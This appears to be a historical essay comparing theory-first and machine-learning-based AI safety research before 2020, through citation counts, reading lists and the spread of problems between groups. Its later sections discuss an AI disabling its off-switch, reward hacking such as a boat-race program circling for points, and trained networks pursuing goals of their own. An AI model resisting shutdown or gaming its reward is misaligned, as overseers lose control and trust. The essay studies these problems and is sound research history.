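| 2024 | 1,010 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

The number of papers on human feedback grew 71-fold in four years, while the number of safety papers overall grew 11-fold. Of the 3,130 human-feedback papers, 98 per cent date from 2023 or later. If a third of the 3,130 cited Christiano and colleagues' paper, it would have gained more than 1,000 citations from these papers alone, nearly all of them at least three years after the period ended.

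This growth is evidence that the 2017 paper was important, but it is poor evidence of how influential ML-based research was in 2019, when nobody could be sure that language models would be trained this way. Comparing the paper's current citation count with that of *Corrigibility* therefore mixes attention at the time with the method's later commercial success.

The counts are rough, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than any single figure. They are counts of papers that use certain words, not of papers that cite a particular work. A paper may use the method under another name, or mention RLHF only in passing. The history's author also widened the searches several times, which raised the counts, and warned that a label such as RLHF tends to appear on arXiv later than the research it describes.

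Because labels came late, these searches undercount theory-first work in particular. Agent foundations barely appears in the counts before 2024, although MIRI's programme was ten years old by then. Its researchers wrote about logical uncertainty, decision theory and reflection, and the name for the whole programme came later. The same history found that agent foundations had a larger share of grants than of papers. That gap may partly reflect the search terms, which probably missed many of the older papers.

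The history includes a simple test of how much the choice of search terms matters. Its author removed the word "interpretability" from the search for papers on that topic because it matched so much ordinary machine-learning research, and the count fell severalfold.

### The size of the audience

Field size affects citation counts even without a commercial boom. A machine-learning paper on safety can attract citations from all of machine learning, while a paper on logic or decision theory has fewer researchers who might cite it.

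The project that classified machine-learning conference papers labelled only nine from 2019 as AI safety. If 1 per cent of the other 2,692 had cited a benchmark for image classifiers, the benchmark would have gained 27 citations, three times as many as if all nine safety papers had cited it. Most of such a paper's citations can therefore come from researchers with no particular interest in safety.

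The usual correction is to divide a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and age. A result of 1 means the paper was cited as often as the average paper of its field and age. The hard part is deciding which field a paper belongs to.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, provides two possible averages. ETO's *AI safety*, with data updated in December 2024, reports an average of 45 citations for AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and 21 for all AI articles from the same years. A theoretical paper from 2017 with 40 citations would score 0.9 as a safety paper and 1.9 as an AI paper. If the average for mathematical logic were 5 citations, the same paper would score 8 as a logic paper.

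Garrabrant and colleagues listed *Logical Induction* on arXiv under artificial intelligence, logic in computer science, mathematical logic and probability, and all of these labels could be reasonable. It is best to report a paper's citation score relative to each plausible field. If theory-first papers come out ahead only when compared with other logic papers, they did well among logicians, but that doesn't show they changed how people build AI.

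### Posts that citation indexes miss

A good deal of safety research from this period first appeared on internet forums. In a comment on the database, Riedel counted 358 web items, including 106 from the AI Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum. These 161 posts have no citations on Google Scholar. They were also selected haphazardly, so their number can't be used to estimate how many posts were written.

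Several of MIRI's main public works in 2018 were posts of this kind. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant used illustrated posts to explain the problem of agents that are part of the world they reason about. They posted a version as an ordinary paper in 2019, and indexes could count citations of that paper but not links to the original posts. Demski also explained a result about logical induction in a series of drawings.

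Leaving out posts affects argument in general, not only theory-first work. Christiano often published arguments about machine-learning systems online, and one of the 2018 exchanges was a debate between him and Yudkowsky about amplification. The omission has the least effect on research that produces experiments for conferences.

One way to include posts is to use forum readers' votes. In *AI Safety Papers*, Gooen (2021) introduced a website for searching the database, which showed blog posts alongside formal papers. He suggested that a later version could combine citations with forum votes. Riedel thought that votes and comment counts would help identify the most notable posts.

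Votes can't simply be added to citations, because a vote takes a second while a citation requires somebody to write a paper, and there is no natural way to decide how many votes equal one citation. Many forum readers also came to AI safety through Yudkowsky's writing, so votes may favour theory-first posts for the same kind of reason that citations favour machine-learning papers. It is safer to rank posts only against others from the same forum and year.

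Gooen also described a more ambitious approach, in which respected researchers would rate a sample of works on, for example, quality, novelty and importance. Less experienced researchers would predict the ratings for every work, and the most accurate would earn rewards. This could rate a proof, an experiment and a forum post on the same scale. But the results would depend on who sat on the panel, as they did when Open Philanthropy's advisers judged MIRI's papers. A panel for this comparison would need members from both sides, and should publish their ratings separately as well as the average.

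### Results that MIRI kept private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would from then on keep most of its results "internal-only" unless it explicitly decided to release them. It expected to release a result mainly when it saw a specific safety benefit in doing so.

The reason for secrecy is that research on making advanced AI safe may also help people build it. If researchers expect to publish everything, they may also avoid risky but necessary topics. The donors' guide accepted this argument and added that charities should not publish too early just to attract donations. It also mentioned a case in 2010 when MIRI had decided against publishing something for similar reasons. But a year earlier, its author had understood that private research would mostly be in addition to MIRI's existing work, and now nearly all of MIRI's research would be private.

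He was uncomfortable with the result. A group that publishes nothing might have valuable secrets, but it might also have failed to produce anything publishable, or be fooling itself about what it has. Funding such groups on trust encourages charlatans, but refusing to fund them encourages people to reveal dangerous ideas. Large donors could read the private work and vouch for it, but he did not know of any such arrangement at MIRI. He also worried that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive to people who might join it.

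He found that MIRI published essentially nothing in 2018 apart from a few posts and some papers with outside co-authors. Riedel and Deibel later reported something similar for 2020, when the only formal MIRI papers in the database had already been available as preprints for several years.

Measures that divide output by money, such as citations per dollar, understate MIRI's productivity because they count all its spending but only the results it published. MIRI spent about $13 million from 2016 to 2019, if AI Impacts' forecast for 2017 was right. Between 42 and 44 per cent of that was spent in 2019, the first full year under its new nondisclosure policy.

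The fairest correction is to compare both sides' output only through 2018 and record MIRI's 2019 output as unknown. This keeps most of MIRI's published work and removes the year when the count is least informative. It also excludes some papers MIRI released in 2019, including *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but these could be reported separately.

Citation counts cannot be corrected for the citations that private results might have earned. Other researchers could not read those results, whatever their quality, so they received no public attention. A low count for MIRI after 2018 is therefore an accurate measure of attention.

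### Counting only citations from safety research

Counting citations only from other safety papers would remove the advantage of a large audience more directly. One of the compilers recognised that he could not identify notable work from ordinary citation counts, because he would need to know whether TAI safety papers in particular cited it. The compilers had tried following such citation trails, but this took too long.

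One can measure who cited whom by fixing a list of safety papers, collecting the reference list of each, and counting how many papers on the list cite each of the others. It helps to count citations from the cited paper's own organisation separately, since researchers naturally cite their colleagues. The invented figures below are for two papers of the same age.

| Invented paper | All citations | From outside safety research | From safety papers by the same organisation | From other safety papers |
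|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-classifier benchmark | 800 | 770 | 10 | 20 |
| Theory of logical uncertainty | 45 | 5 | 25 | 15 |

The benchmark has almost 18 times as many citations as the theory paper. Counting only citations from safety papers, the theory paper leads by 40 to 30. If citations from the same organisation are also excluded, the benchmark leads by 20 to 15. This last count is the fairest of the three as a measure of attention within the field, because small groups that publish a lot on one subject, as MIRI did, can greatly raise their count among safety papers by citing their own work.

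The results still depend on the list of safety papers. If the compilers missed a group's papers, they also missed the citations in those papers. Forum posts are harder to include because they usually link to each other and have no reference list. Counting the links would include the posts, but the comparison would be fair only if the list of posts were complete enough.

Counting only citations from safety researchers also leaves out useful evidence. One aim of ML-based safety researchers was to persuade mainstream machine-learning researchers to work on safety problems, and citations from outside the field are among the few signs that they succeeded. Both counts are useful, because the full count shows how far a paper reached and the restricted count shows how much safety researchers used it.

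### Other surveys of the literature

Other studies of safety papers cover far more or far less than the database. ETO estimates that researchers published 31,270 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, about 2 per cent of all AI articles, and that yearly output grew by 313 per cent. If the growth was steady, about 4,000 of the articles appeared in 2019, more than 40 times the database's 92 technical papers. The research organisation ETO ranks first, Carnegie Mellon University, is not among the database's 17.

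Theory-first research would be a very small part of the field as ETO defines it. Even if all 92 of the database's papers for 2019 had been theory-first, they would have made up little more than 2 per cent of ETO's total. Most of ETO's articles are evidently by people with no connection to either of the groups compared here.

At the opposite extreme, the conference project classified 0.3 per cent of accepted papers as safety papers in 2019 and 8.3 per cent in 2026. It used the same classifier for every year, so the trend is more trustworthy than the level. It covered few theory-first papers, so it can show the growth of machine-learning-based work but little about the balance between the two approaches.

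The 2026 history covers 323 events, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, each assigned to a topic. The share of events in foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026. The fall does not measure the decline of theory alone, because the category combines agent foundations with forecasting, value learning and broad strategic questions of the kind FHI studied. The early period also contains only nine events, so 67 per cent is about six of them. The author acknowledged that the number of events reflects how thoroughly he searched each period as well as what happened in it.

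In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used computational tools to map 3,550 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. They described four responses to the tension between the two communities, ranging from open confrontation to work on shared problems, which they favoured. MIRI and OpenAI would both be on the safety side in their study, and the disagreement between theory-first and ML-grounded researchers would be within that side.

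## What were newcomers told to read?

Reading lists show what their compilers thought newcomers had to know before starting research, whereas citations come mostly from people who already do research. A list can also affect who joins the field. A student who likes programming may give up on a list that opens with mathematical logic and conclude that AI safety isn't for her.

### Logic and decision theory first

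Soares wrote *A Guide to MIRI's Research* to advise students who wanted to become MIRI researchers. The guide appeared shortly before MIRI's technical agenda and replaced an older list of recommended courses by Louie Helm, according to MIRI. Soares starts with set theory, computability, logic and probability. He also recommends introductions to statistics, machine learning and AI, but describes MIRI's research as much closer to pure mathematics than to practical machine learning.

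Six research topics follow these basics. Together they list 31 numbered readings, ten of them on decision theory. All 31 consist of proof or argument, and none reports an experiment on a machine-learning system.

Newcomers needed logic for readings such as a paper by Mihaly Barasz and colleagues on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The players can be computer programs that read each other's code. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither finishes, because program A runs program B, which runs A, and so on. Barasz and colleagues studied programs that instead choose according to what they can prove about each other. Provability logic, which describes what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, gives a quick way to work out what two such programs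 will do.

Soares uses a short program to explain why he thought decision theory was unfinished. An agent in the program can output One, Two or Three, which lead to a low, medium and high payoff. Its internal table wrongly lists Two as leading to the high payoff, so it outputs Two and gets the medium one. Three seems to be the best action, but the agent is part of a fixed program and will always output Two, so it is unclear what "if it had output Three" means. To give that phrase a meaning, someone has to construct an altered version of the program, and Soares thought nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to do that.

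The guide was also part of MIRI's recruitment. Soares wrote that researchers usually joined either by attending a MIRI workshop and getting to know the staff, or by solving an open problem from MIRI's research forum and posting the answer. Newcomers who had skipped the logic could contribute little by either route.

In March 2019 MIRI changed this advice for most of the people it wanted to hire. It told programmers and computer scientists to apply for its workshops on AI risk and for engineering jobs, and said they didn't need to know its research beforehand. For people who wanted to learn about agent foundations, it still recommended *Embedded Agency*, the illustrated series by Demski and Garrabrant, and a set of exercises on fixed points. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. For example, 1 is a fixed point of squaring. Garrabrant advised newcomers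 to learn enough mathematics to understand every theorem about fixed points. The logical induction algorithm uses one such theorem to set its daily prices.

### Machine learning first

*AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) puts the subjects almost in the opposite order. Leike wrote it in August for 80,000 Hours, for undergraduates planning a degree and people moving into AI safety from other fields. His main subjects are machine learning, statistics, reinforcement learning, deep learning, classical AI, game theory and philosophy. He lists formal logic separately, with complexity theory and the formal verification of software, among subjects he calls more remotely related.

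Leike thought reinforcement learning was then the most promising route to general intelligence, which partly explains this order. He advised readers to do a PhD in machine learning, statistics or a similar field, establish themselves there first, and turn to safety in the last year or two. He suggested 19 groups for internships and doctorates, including DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, but not MIRI.

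He told undergraduates to choose mathematics and theoretical computer science over applied courses, to write a theoretical thesis, and to attend MIRIx workshops, run by local groups that study MIRI's problems. For research problems he pointed to four agendas: *Concrete Problems*, MIRI's two agendas, and a paper on research priorities by Russell and colleagues. A student who followed this advice would learn about MIRI's problems and also have the training to work on almost any other group's.

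80,000 Hours later added a note recommending CHAI's *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* instead, describing it as more comprehensive and up to date. An early version of the bibliography, whose newest entries date from 2016, has 14 categories and rates each entry from 1 (highest priority) to 5. Nine of the 24 entries rated 1 are general background, and all nine teach machine learning. CHAI acknowledged that nobody knew how future AI systems would be built, but still thought safety researchers needed a solid understanding of current methods.

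The other 15 are more evenly divided. Four are theory-first: *Logical Induction*, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an early essay by Yudkowsky on AI risk. Five are ML-grounded, including *Concrete Problems* and a 2013 paper on adversarial examples by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. The remaining six fit neither category well. Three are posts by Paul Christiano, and the others are MIRI's machine-learning agenda, a lecture by Alan Turing and a book on teaching machines morality.

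CHAI also had a category for theoretical foundations, arguing that theory could reduce the need for trial and error where testing is difficult or expensive. MIRI researchers wrote or co-wrote seven of the nine entries rated 1 or 2 in that category. But CHAI rated MIRI's agent foundations agenda 2, below *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's machine-learning agenda, which were both rated 1.

### Krakovna's list, item by item

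*Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2016) is a shorter list for people who wanted to learn the field's main ideas. Krakovna helped found FLI and later joined DeepMind. FLI's copy is dated 29 February 2016 but includes papers from 2017, so it is a later revision. The date on her own blog's version, 19 October 2017 (Krakovna, 2017), is probably closer to the list's actual date.

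The list has ten introductions to why AI might be dangerous, then eight technical overviews and 18 technical works, and finally links to five larger collections. The 26 overviews and technical works divide as follows by method and by the kind of system they assume, with "mixed" for those that fit neither side.

| | Technical overviews | Technical works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theory-first** | Soares and Fallenstein's agenda; Soares on alignment theory; Bostrom's *Superintelligence*; Omohundro on AI drives | Milli on obedient robots; Amin on inferring rewards over many tasks; Hadfield-Menell on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and on off-switches; Everitt on corrupted rewards; Everitt and Hutter on wireheading; Orseau on wireheading; Soares on corrigibility; Armstrong and Levinstein on low-impact AI; Garrabrant on logical induction | 14 |
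| **ML-grounded** | *Concrete Problems* | Saunders on human intervention in training; Amodei and Clark on faulty rewards; Christiano and Leike on human preferences; Abel on human guidance for learners | 5 |
| **Mixed** | Taylor's agenda; FLI's research priorities; Steinhardt on short- and long-term challenges | Evans on inconsistent people; Orseau and Armstrong on interruptible agents; El Mhamdi on interruptible groups of agents; Babcock on containment | 7 |

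"Wireheading" is another name for reward tampering. Amodei and Clark gave a simpler example of a faulty reward, in which a program playing a boat-racing game scored higher by going in circles and hitting the same targets than by racing.

The mixed works are hard to place for different reasons. Orseau and Armstrong, for example, used theory to study actual learning methods, proving that some kinds of reinforcement learner are easier to interrupt safely than others. Babcock and colleagues gave practical advice on confining a dangerous program, without modelling an ideal agent or running an experiment.

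Of the 26 works, 54 per cent are theory-first, 19 per cent ML-grounded and 27 per cent mixed. Theory-first works would still lead by 14 to 12 if all seven mixed works counted as ML-grounded. Sorting the works by employer would miss most of the theory-first ones, because MIRI staff wrote only five of the 26.

The result depends much more on what Krakovna left out. She says she omitted safe exploration, distributional shift, adversarial examples and interpretability because they were less neglected. Nearly all the research on those topics is ML-grounded, so including two or three works on each would have erased the theory-first lead.

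Krakovna's choice to exclude some topics also explains most of the difference between her list and CHAI's. Four of CHAI's top-rated works are on those topics. Without them, CHAI's top-rated research would include four theory-first works and one ML-grounded work, a theory-first lead much like the one on Krakovna's list.

| List | Items counted | Theory-first | ML-grounded | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
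| Soares, for MIRI | 31 numbered readings | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Leike, for 80,000 Hours | 4 research agendas | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| CHAI | 24 top-rated entries | 17% | 58% | 25% |
| CHAI, without general background | 15 top-rated entries | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| Krakovna | 26 overviews and technical works | 54% | 19% | 27% |

Outside MIRI, people who compiled reading lists usually advised newcomers to learn machine learning and gave theory-first papers a large share of the safety reading. A newcomer in 2016 or 2017 could easily have trained in machine learning while learning from theorists what the safety problem was.

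Jacob Steinhardt's *AI Alignment Research Overview* (2019) suggests that this was changing. Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems*. His overview classifies open problems rather than listing readings, so it has no share of items to compare. According to Dan Hendrycks's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Steinhardt divided the remaining work into technical alignment, detecting failures in advance, learning good methods from experience, and combining all of these in large systems. Most of the document covers technical alignment. Its first topic is how to keep systems reliable in situations unlike their training, which *Concrete Problems* emphasized less.

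Steinhardt's overview and Soares's guide both discuss counterfactual reasoning. Soares wanted a theory of what it would mean for a fixed program to do something other than what it does. Steinhardt suggested, among other things, generating a family of simulated environments in which researchers could see what happens when something changes. A newcomer with a simulator could start on this without knowing logic.

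### What the literature surveys leave out

Once newcomers had learned the basics, they could turn to surveys of recent research, whose authors chose what to cover quite differently. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter, collected references for the emerging field. It covered the safety problems that researchers had identified, proposed solutions, predictions of when AGI might arrive, and public policy. It included ordinary research on reliable machine learning only where it was relevant to AGI.

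The annual guide for donors by the pseudonymous writer Larks arranges papers mainly by the organisation that produced them. This suits donors, who give money to organisations. Readers can easily find MIRI's output this way, but they can also easily overlook theory by researchers at CHAI or DeepMind.

Rohin Shah took the opposite approach in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. He named no authors or organisations in the text, partly so that readers would judge arguments without relying on who made them. He chose from about 500 articles, mostly from 2019, and linked to more than 300. He grouped them by topic and warned that the order of the topics reflected how they connected, not their importance.

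Shah barely covered interpretability, uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples or assured autonomy (ways of making sure autonomous systems are safe), because he hadn't followed those fields. He also left out most papers whose main contribution was a better score on some measure, since there is little to say about them in a yearly review. Both decisions reduce the share of ML-grounded work in his review.

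He gave decision theory even less space, with a single sentence in his summary saying that there was work he hadn't followed very much. Other theoretical topics got more space, including the problem of agents that are part of their environment and the argument that a trained network might pursue a goal of its own. The review is therefore a good guide to what a well-informed researcher at CHAI found conceptually interesting, but the space it gives each side is a poor measure of how much work that side did.

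### A weekly newsletter and three series of posts

Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, also ran the Alignment Newsletter, which his speaker's biography in *What's been happening in AI alignment* described as a popular weekly publication. He and several other contributors summarised new papers and posts, and put their opinions under separate headings so that readers could tell a paper's claims from a reviewer's reaction. The team also kept a public spreadsheet of every summary.

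An issue from autumn 2019 has nine items, none of them on logic or decision theory. They include Steinhardt's overview, a paper on teaching systems social norms, an experiment with human advice in the game Minecraft, OpenAI's work on a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube, and a report on Chinese AI policy.

The same issue has a long summary of experiments at Ought, in which a judge chose between two answers to a question, one from an honest expert and one from a malicious expert. Ought gave the malicious expert extra advantages to imitate a very capable deceiver. Judges didn't develop general strategies for finding the truth on their own, as Ought had hoped, and malicious experts sometimes won through avoidable mistakes. Shah thought the experiments were too exploratory to support big conclusions. Subscribers could read about this work and its limits in a few minutes, long before any formal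 paper on it.

The AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion that opened in 2018, featured three longer introductions, each a series of posts. *Embedded Agency*, the only theory-first series, introduced MIRI's theory. Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* explained his proposal for training AI assistants in stages, and Shah's *Value Learning* considered whether a system could learn what people want. In March 2019, MIRI's guide recommended the forum and the related site LessWrong as the main places for public discussion, in place of the forum where MIRI had once asked newcomers to post their solutions.

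Some posts in these series had first appeared on personal blogs several years earlier, so counting posts by repost date would make 2018 look like a very productive year for conceptual work.

### Faults in the measure, and how to check them

Compilers tend to recommend work by people they know. About a tenth of the roughly 100 entries that CHAI rated 1 or 2 have Russell or his Berkeley colleague Pieter Abbeel as an author, and another tenth are posts by Christiano. Some of this is reasonable, as Russell helped to invent inverse reinforcement learning, which CHAI could hardly leave out. Krakovna thanked Janos Kramar for feedback on her list, which includes the containment paper he co-wrote. To separate merit from acquaintance, someone could ask people outside each compiler's circle to choose works from the same period, then compare their choices with the compiler's.

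The lists are also not independent of each other. Leike and CHAI recommend the same parts of several textbooks, such as chapters 1 to 17 of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, and both misspell the physicist David MacKay's name as "McKay". Almost certainly, one copied from the other or both copied from a third list. Krakovna had also commented on Leike's syllabus. Agreement between these lists therefore counts for less than agreement between lists compiled independently.

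People who compile reading lists also revise them without saying what they changed. When *MIRI Research Guide* first appeared, a commenter asked why it mentioned no AI book. The present version has sections on AI and machine learning, but it still states that no formal theory of logical uncertainty exists, and its readings on that subject leave out *Logical Induction*. Although MIRI had planned to update the guide regularly, by its own later account it made only light changes after 2015.

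Saved copies in the Internet Archive can solve much of this problem. A researcher could take the last copy of each list from every year, record which items were added or removed, and count the items in each version separately. The Alignment Newsletter is easier to study because its issues appeared in order and its spreadsheet covers all of them. Sorting its summaries by year would show whether the share of theory-first work rose or fell.

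Counting items also gives a book the same weight as a blog post. CHAI lists the textbook *Deep Learning* as two items, chapters 1 to 5 and chapters 6 to 12, while Leike lists it as one. If *Superintelligence* takes 30 hours to read and each of the other 25 works on Krakovna's list takes three, the theory-first share would rise from 54 per cent of the items to 66 per cent of the reading time. Weighting items by page count would be a rough correction, although ten pages of proofs may take longer to read than a hundred pages of Bostrom.

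None of these counts measures what newcomers read. Soares told his readers to skip material they knew, drop books they disliked and skim a long thesis on moral uncertainty, so he did not expect anyone to read the whole list. Download figures, book sales and the newsletter's link clicks would show which items interested newcomers, but they may never have opened the papers they downloaded.

A survey would be better evidence. Researchers who entered the field between 2014 and 2019 could say what they had read before their first safety job or project, who recommended it, and whether it changed what they worked on. Their memories would be imperfect, and they might exaggerate how much they had read of works that later became famous. The survey would also miss everyone who started on a list and gave up. MIRI and the company teams could reach some of those people by surveying unsuccessful applicants,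 whose answers would help show whether the logic in one list or the machine learning in another had discouraged them.

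## Did the larger side decide which problems others worked on?

By the end of 2019 the ML-grounded groups probably had more researchers than MIRI, and their best-known papers had many more citations. But newcomers still learned much of what could go wrong with advanced AI from theorists. A group's size doesn't show whether it chose the field's problems, because a large group may spend years on a question that a small one posed, and two groups may reach the same question independently. Tracing particular problems from one group to the next gives better evidence.

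### How to trace a problem

A historian would first describe the problem without jargon, since groups often rename what they borrow. She would then find its earliest published statement and list the works in which people on the other side took it up. For each work, she would look for a route the idea could have taken, such as a shared author or a workshop, and check whether the later authors credited the earlier ones. She would also search statistics, economics and ordinary machine learning for older versions that both sides could have used.

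*Concrete Problems* came out in June 2016, a few weeks before MIRI announced its machine-learning agenda, and both cover reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift. The order of publication is weak evidence that MIRI borrowed these problems, because hardly anyone could read one paper and write another on eight problems in that time. Paul Christiano had also contributed ideas to both, so a common source is more likely than borrowing.

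The test also covers only published work. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, met this difficulty when he traced the field's turn towards experiments in *What just happened?*. He concentrates on Christiano because Christiano wrote so much down. Ngo's impression is that Carl Shulman had similar ideas but published them much later, and that Dario Amodei argued for simply scaling up deep learning in a long document that he wrote around 2018 but never released. Anyone working only from published papers would probably give Christiano too much credit.

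### Switching a system off

Corrigibility, the problem of designing an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off, came from the theory-first side. Soares and Fallenstein included it in MIRI's 2014 agenda, then wrote the paper "Corrigibility" with Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. Ordinary machine-learning researchers had little reason to study the problem, because systems such as Atari-playing programs could not stop anyone from switching them off.

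The problem reached DeepMind through Armstrong, who wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* in 2016 with Laurent Orseau, a researcher there, but it changed in the process. In the annual guide for donors, *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Evaluation*, the pseudonymous Larks pointed out that Armstrong's new work seemed to deal only with interruptions during training. The work would not keep an AI from predicting an interruption or trying to prevent it, which was what had worried MIRI.

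At CHAI, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a possible solution to the problem in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it disables its off-switch and carries out the plan, it expects a value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch alone and its owner stops only bad plans, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by letting its owner decide because it treats her decision as evidence about what she wants.

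Ryan Carey replied from MIRI in 2017 that this breaks down if the robot starts with badly wrong beliefs about human values. If the robot is certain that its plan is worth 10, and thinks its owner presses the switch by accident 1 per cent of the time, leaving the switch alone is worth only 9.9, so the robot should disable it. Larks wasn't fully convinced, because he thought that with accidents so rare, the robot ought to take a press as very strong evidence that the plan was bad. He is right about a robot with some doubt. If it gives a 10 per cent chance to the plan being bad, and its owner errs 1 per cent of the time whether the plan is good or bad, one press raises that chance to about 92 per cent. But if the chance starts at zero, no evidence can change it, and that was one of the cases Carey had in mind.

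Christiano also wrote about corrigibility on his blog in 2017, while at OpenAI. By then researchers connected with DeepMind, CHAI and OpenAI had all worked on a problem that MIRI had named. CHAI also influenced MIRI's side, which was now arguing about CHAI's solution in CHAI's terms.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking has too many sources for either side to claim it. Economists had Goodhart's law, Bird and Layzell reported in 2002 on a circuit that had accidentally evolved into a radio, and theorists had studied ideal agents that tamper with their own rewards. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) cited work of all three kinds, including MIRI's, and added a list of problems that ordinary researchers could run experiments on.

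Larks thought such papers have two uses, to establish which ideas matter most and to give new researchers something to start on. He also noticed that newer ones replace older ones, because people who want a single paper to give newcomers tend to switch to the latest. New theorems, by contrast, rarely make old ones less useful. CHAI's bibliography, which ranked *Concrete Problems* above MIRI's first agenda, fits that pattern of replacement. If Larks is right, this kind of influence can pass quickly from one group to another.

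The 2017 edition of Larks's guide mentioned about 95 papers that answered the call in *Concrete Problems*. That is a lot for a paper 18 months old, but his own example shows why 95 is an upper limit on its influence. Kunal Menda and colleagues had worked on safe exploration, one of the paper's five problems, by training a program to imitate an expert and explore a little without straying far from what the expert would do. Larks thought their method was largely an extension of Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho's work on self-driving cars, and he wasn't sure how much credit *Concrete Problems* deserved for inspiring it.

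Larks was just as careful about crediting MIRI. A workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme led to a 2016 paper by Tom Everitt and others about agents that can change their own goals. It proves a version of an old argument that Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill, would refuse a pill that made him want to. Everitt later worked on reward tampering at DeepMind, so MIRI's workshops could plausibly have influenced DeepMind's research. But Everitt had been at the Australian National University (ANU), where a strong group was already doing this kind of theory, and Larks thought the workshop might not deserve much of the credit.

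### Networks with goals of their own

Yudkowsky and Christiano had both raised the idea of a trained network that pursues its own goal before *Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced terms for it in mid-2019. Larks compared the situation to a company that rewards each subsidiary for its own profits, or to evolution, which produced humans who then build AI.

Machine learning researchers already knew part of the problem as distributional shift. Hubinger and his co-authors worried about a worse failure, in which the network remains competent but uses its abilities to pursue the wrong goal.

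In December 2019 Larks judged the paper excellent, and Rohin Shah covered its argument in his review of the field the next month. The paper therefore got attention, but six months was hardly enough for anyone to design, run and publish experiments on it, so the test can't show whether it changed what ML-grounded researchers did before 2020. The 2026 history of the field dates the study of AI models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to January 2024. That work could be a late result of the 2019 paper, but the dates alone don't establish it.

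### Learning rewards from human judgements

The earliest work behind this idea came from outside AI safety. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell helped to invent, was an established method well before he founded CHAI. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues turned two scores into a probability with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952. Machine-learning researchers had also taught programs from people's rankings for several years before that, and Christiano and colleagues presented their method as a way to extend that work to deep learning.

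Some of the reasons for using these methods on safety came from theorists. MIRI's 2014 agenda included the question of how to teach a system what people value. Larks thought the 2017 paper applied an idea Christiano had long discussed on his blog, that people could train one AI, which would then help train another. According to Ngo, Christiano had written several agent foundations papers before he turned to deep learning.

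Two of his five co-authors had similar histories. Jan Leike was lead author of a 2016 paper with MIRI researchers about agents that must predict other agents like themselves. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, had given talks warning about the risks of general AI and, Ngo writes, was an early member of LessWrong, the forum where many people first read Yudkowsky. So three of the six people who wrote the most successful ML-grounded safety paper of the period had earlier ties to theorists or their forum, though its method came from machine learning.

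| Idea | Earliest source | Uptake by the end of 2019 | Main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | MIRI, with a co-author at FHI | DeepMind, CHAI, Christiano at OpenAI | Theory to ML-grounded groups, with replies from CHAI |
| Reward hacking | Several, some from long before 2014 | Both sides | No single direction |
| Learned optimisers | Yudkowsky and Christiano | Discussion, with no known experiments | Too early to tell |
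| Learning rewards from people | Statistics and machine learning | CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind | Machine learning supplied the method, theorists some of the motive |

Four ideas are a small sample, and they favour the theorists, because a historian of AI safety naturally picks problems that safety researchers talk about. A row for image-classifier robustness would have looked different, because that problem originated in machine learning and nearly all its uptake was there.

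Corrigibility is the clearest example of how a group's influence can differ from its size. MIRI posed the problem in 2014, when it did all the technical research that AI Impacts counted, so the larger side did set the question then. Others were still working on it in 2017, after MIRI had lost its lead in funding. A group's size in 2014 may therefore be a better guide to which problems people worked on in 2019 than its size in 2019.

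### What people at the time thought

Sebastian Farquhar, who wrote the 2017 estimates for AI Impacts, called MIRI's agenda the largest coherent research project in the field. He meant that one group was working on one plan, while other researchers were spread over many. That doesn't mean MIRI decided what the others worked on. He also thought the field needed more senior researchers to take *Concrete Problems* forward, for the sake of diversity. His article therefore showed theory ahead and the ML-grounded agenda short of people, nearly the reverse of the picture in 2019.

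Larks credited MIRI with much of the early work of building a movement around AI risk. He also valued its research because he thought few people elsewhere, even among those worried about AI, would have produced it. That may be a good reason to donate to MIRI, but it weakens the claim that MIRI directed the field, because it implies that few people outside MIRI had taken up agent foundations. MIRI's influence came from the problems that others could restate in their own terms, such as corrigibility. Its work on logical uncertainty did not spread in the same way.

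In the Alignment Newsletter, Dan Hendrycks accused the alignment community of territorialism. He wanted it to welcome strong researchers who don't post on its forums or belong to effective altruism, and warned that it wouldn't grow if it sneered at people whose work was also useful in the short term. In 2022 he and a co-author argued that the older approaches, centred on mathematics and theory, had made little progress, and that deep learning is hard to describe in the precise, universal terms some theorists want. They wrote that most of the safety community was focused on reinforcement learning when Hendrycks began his PhD, and that he chose deep learning instead.

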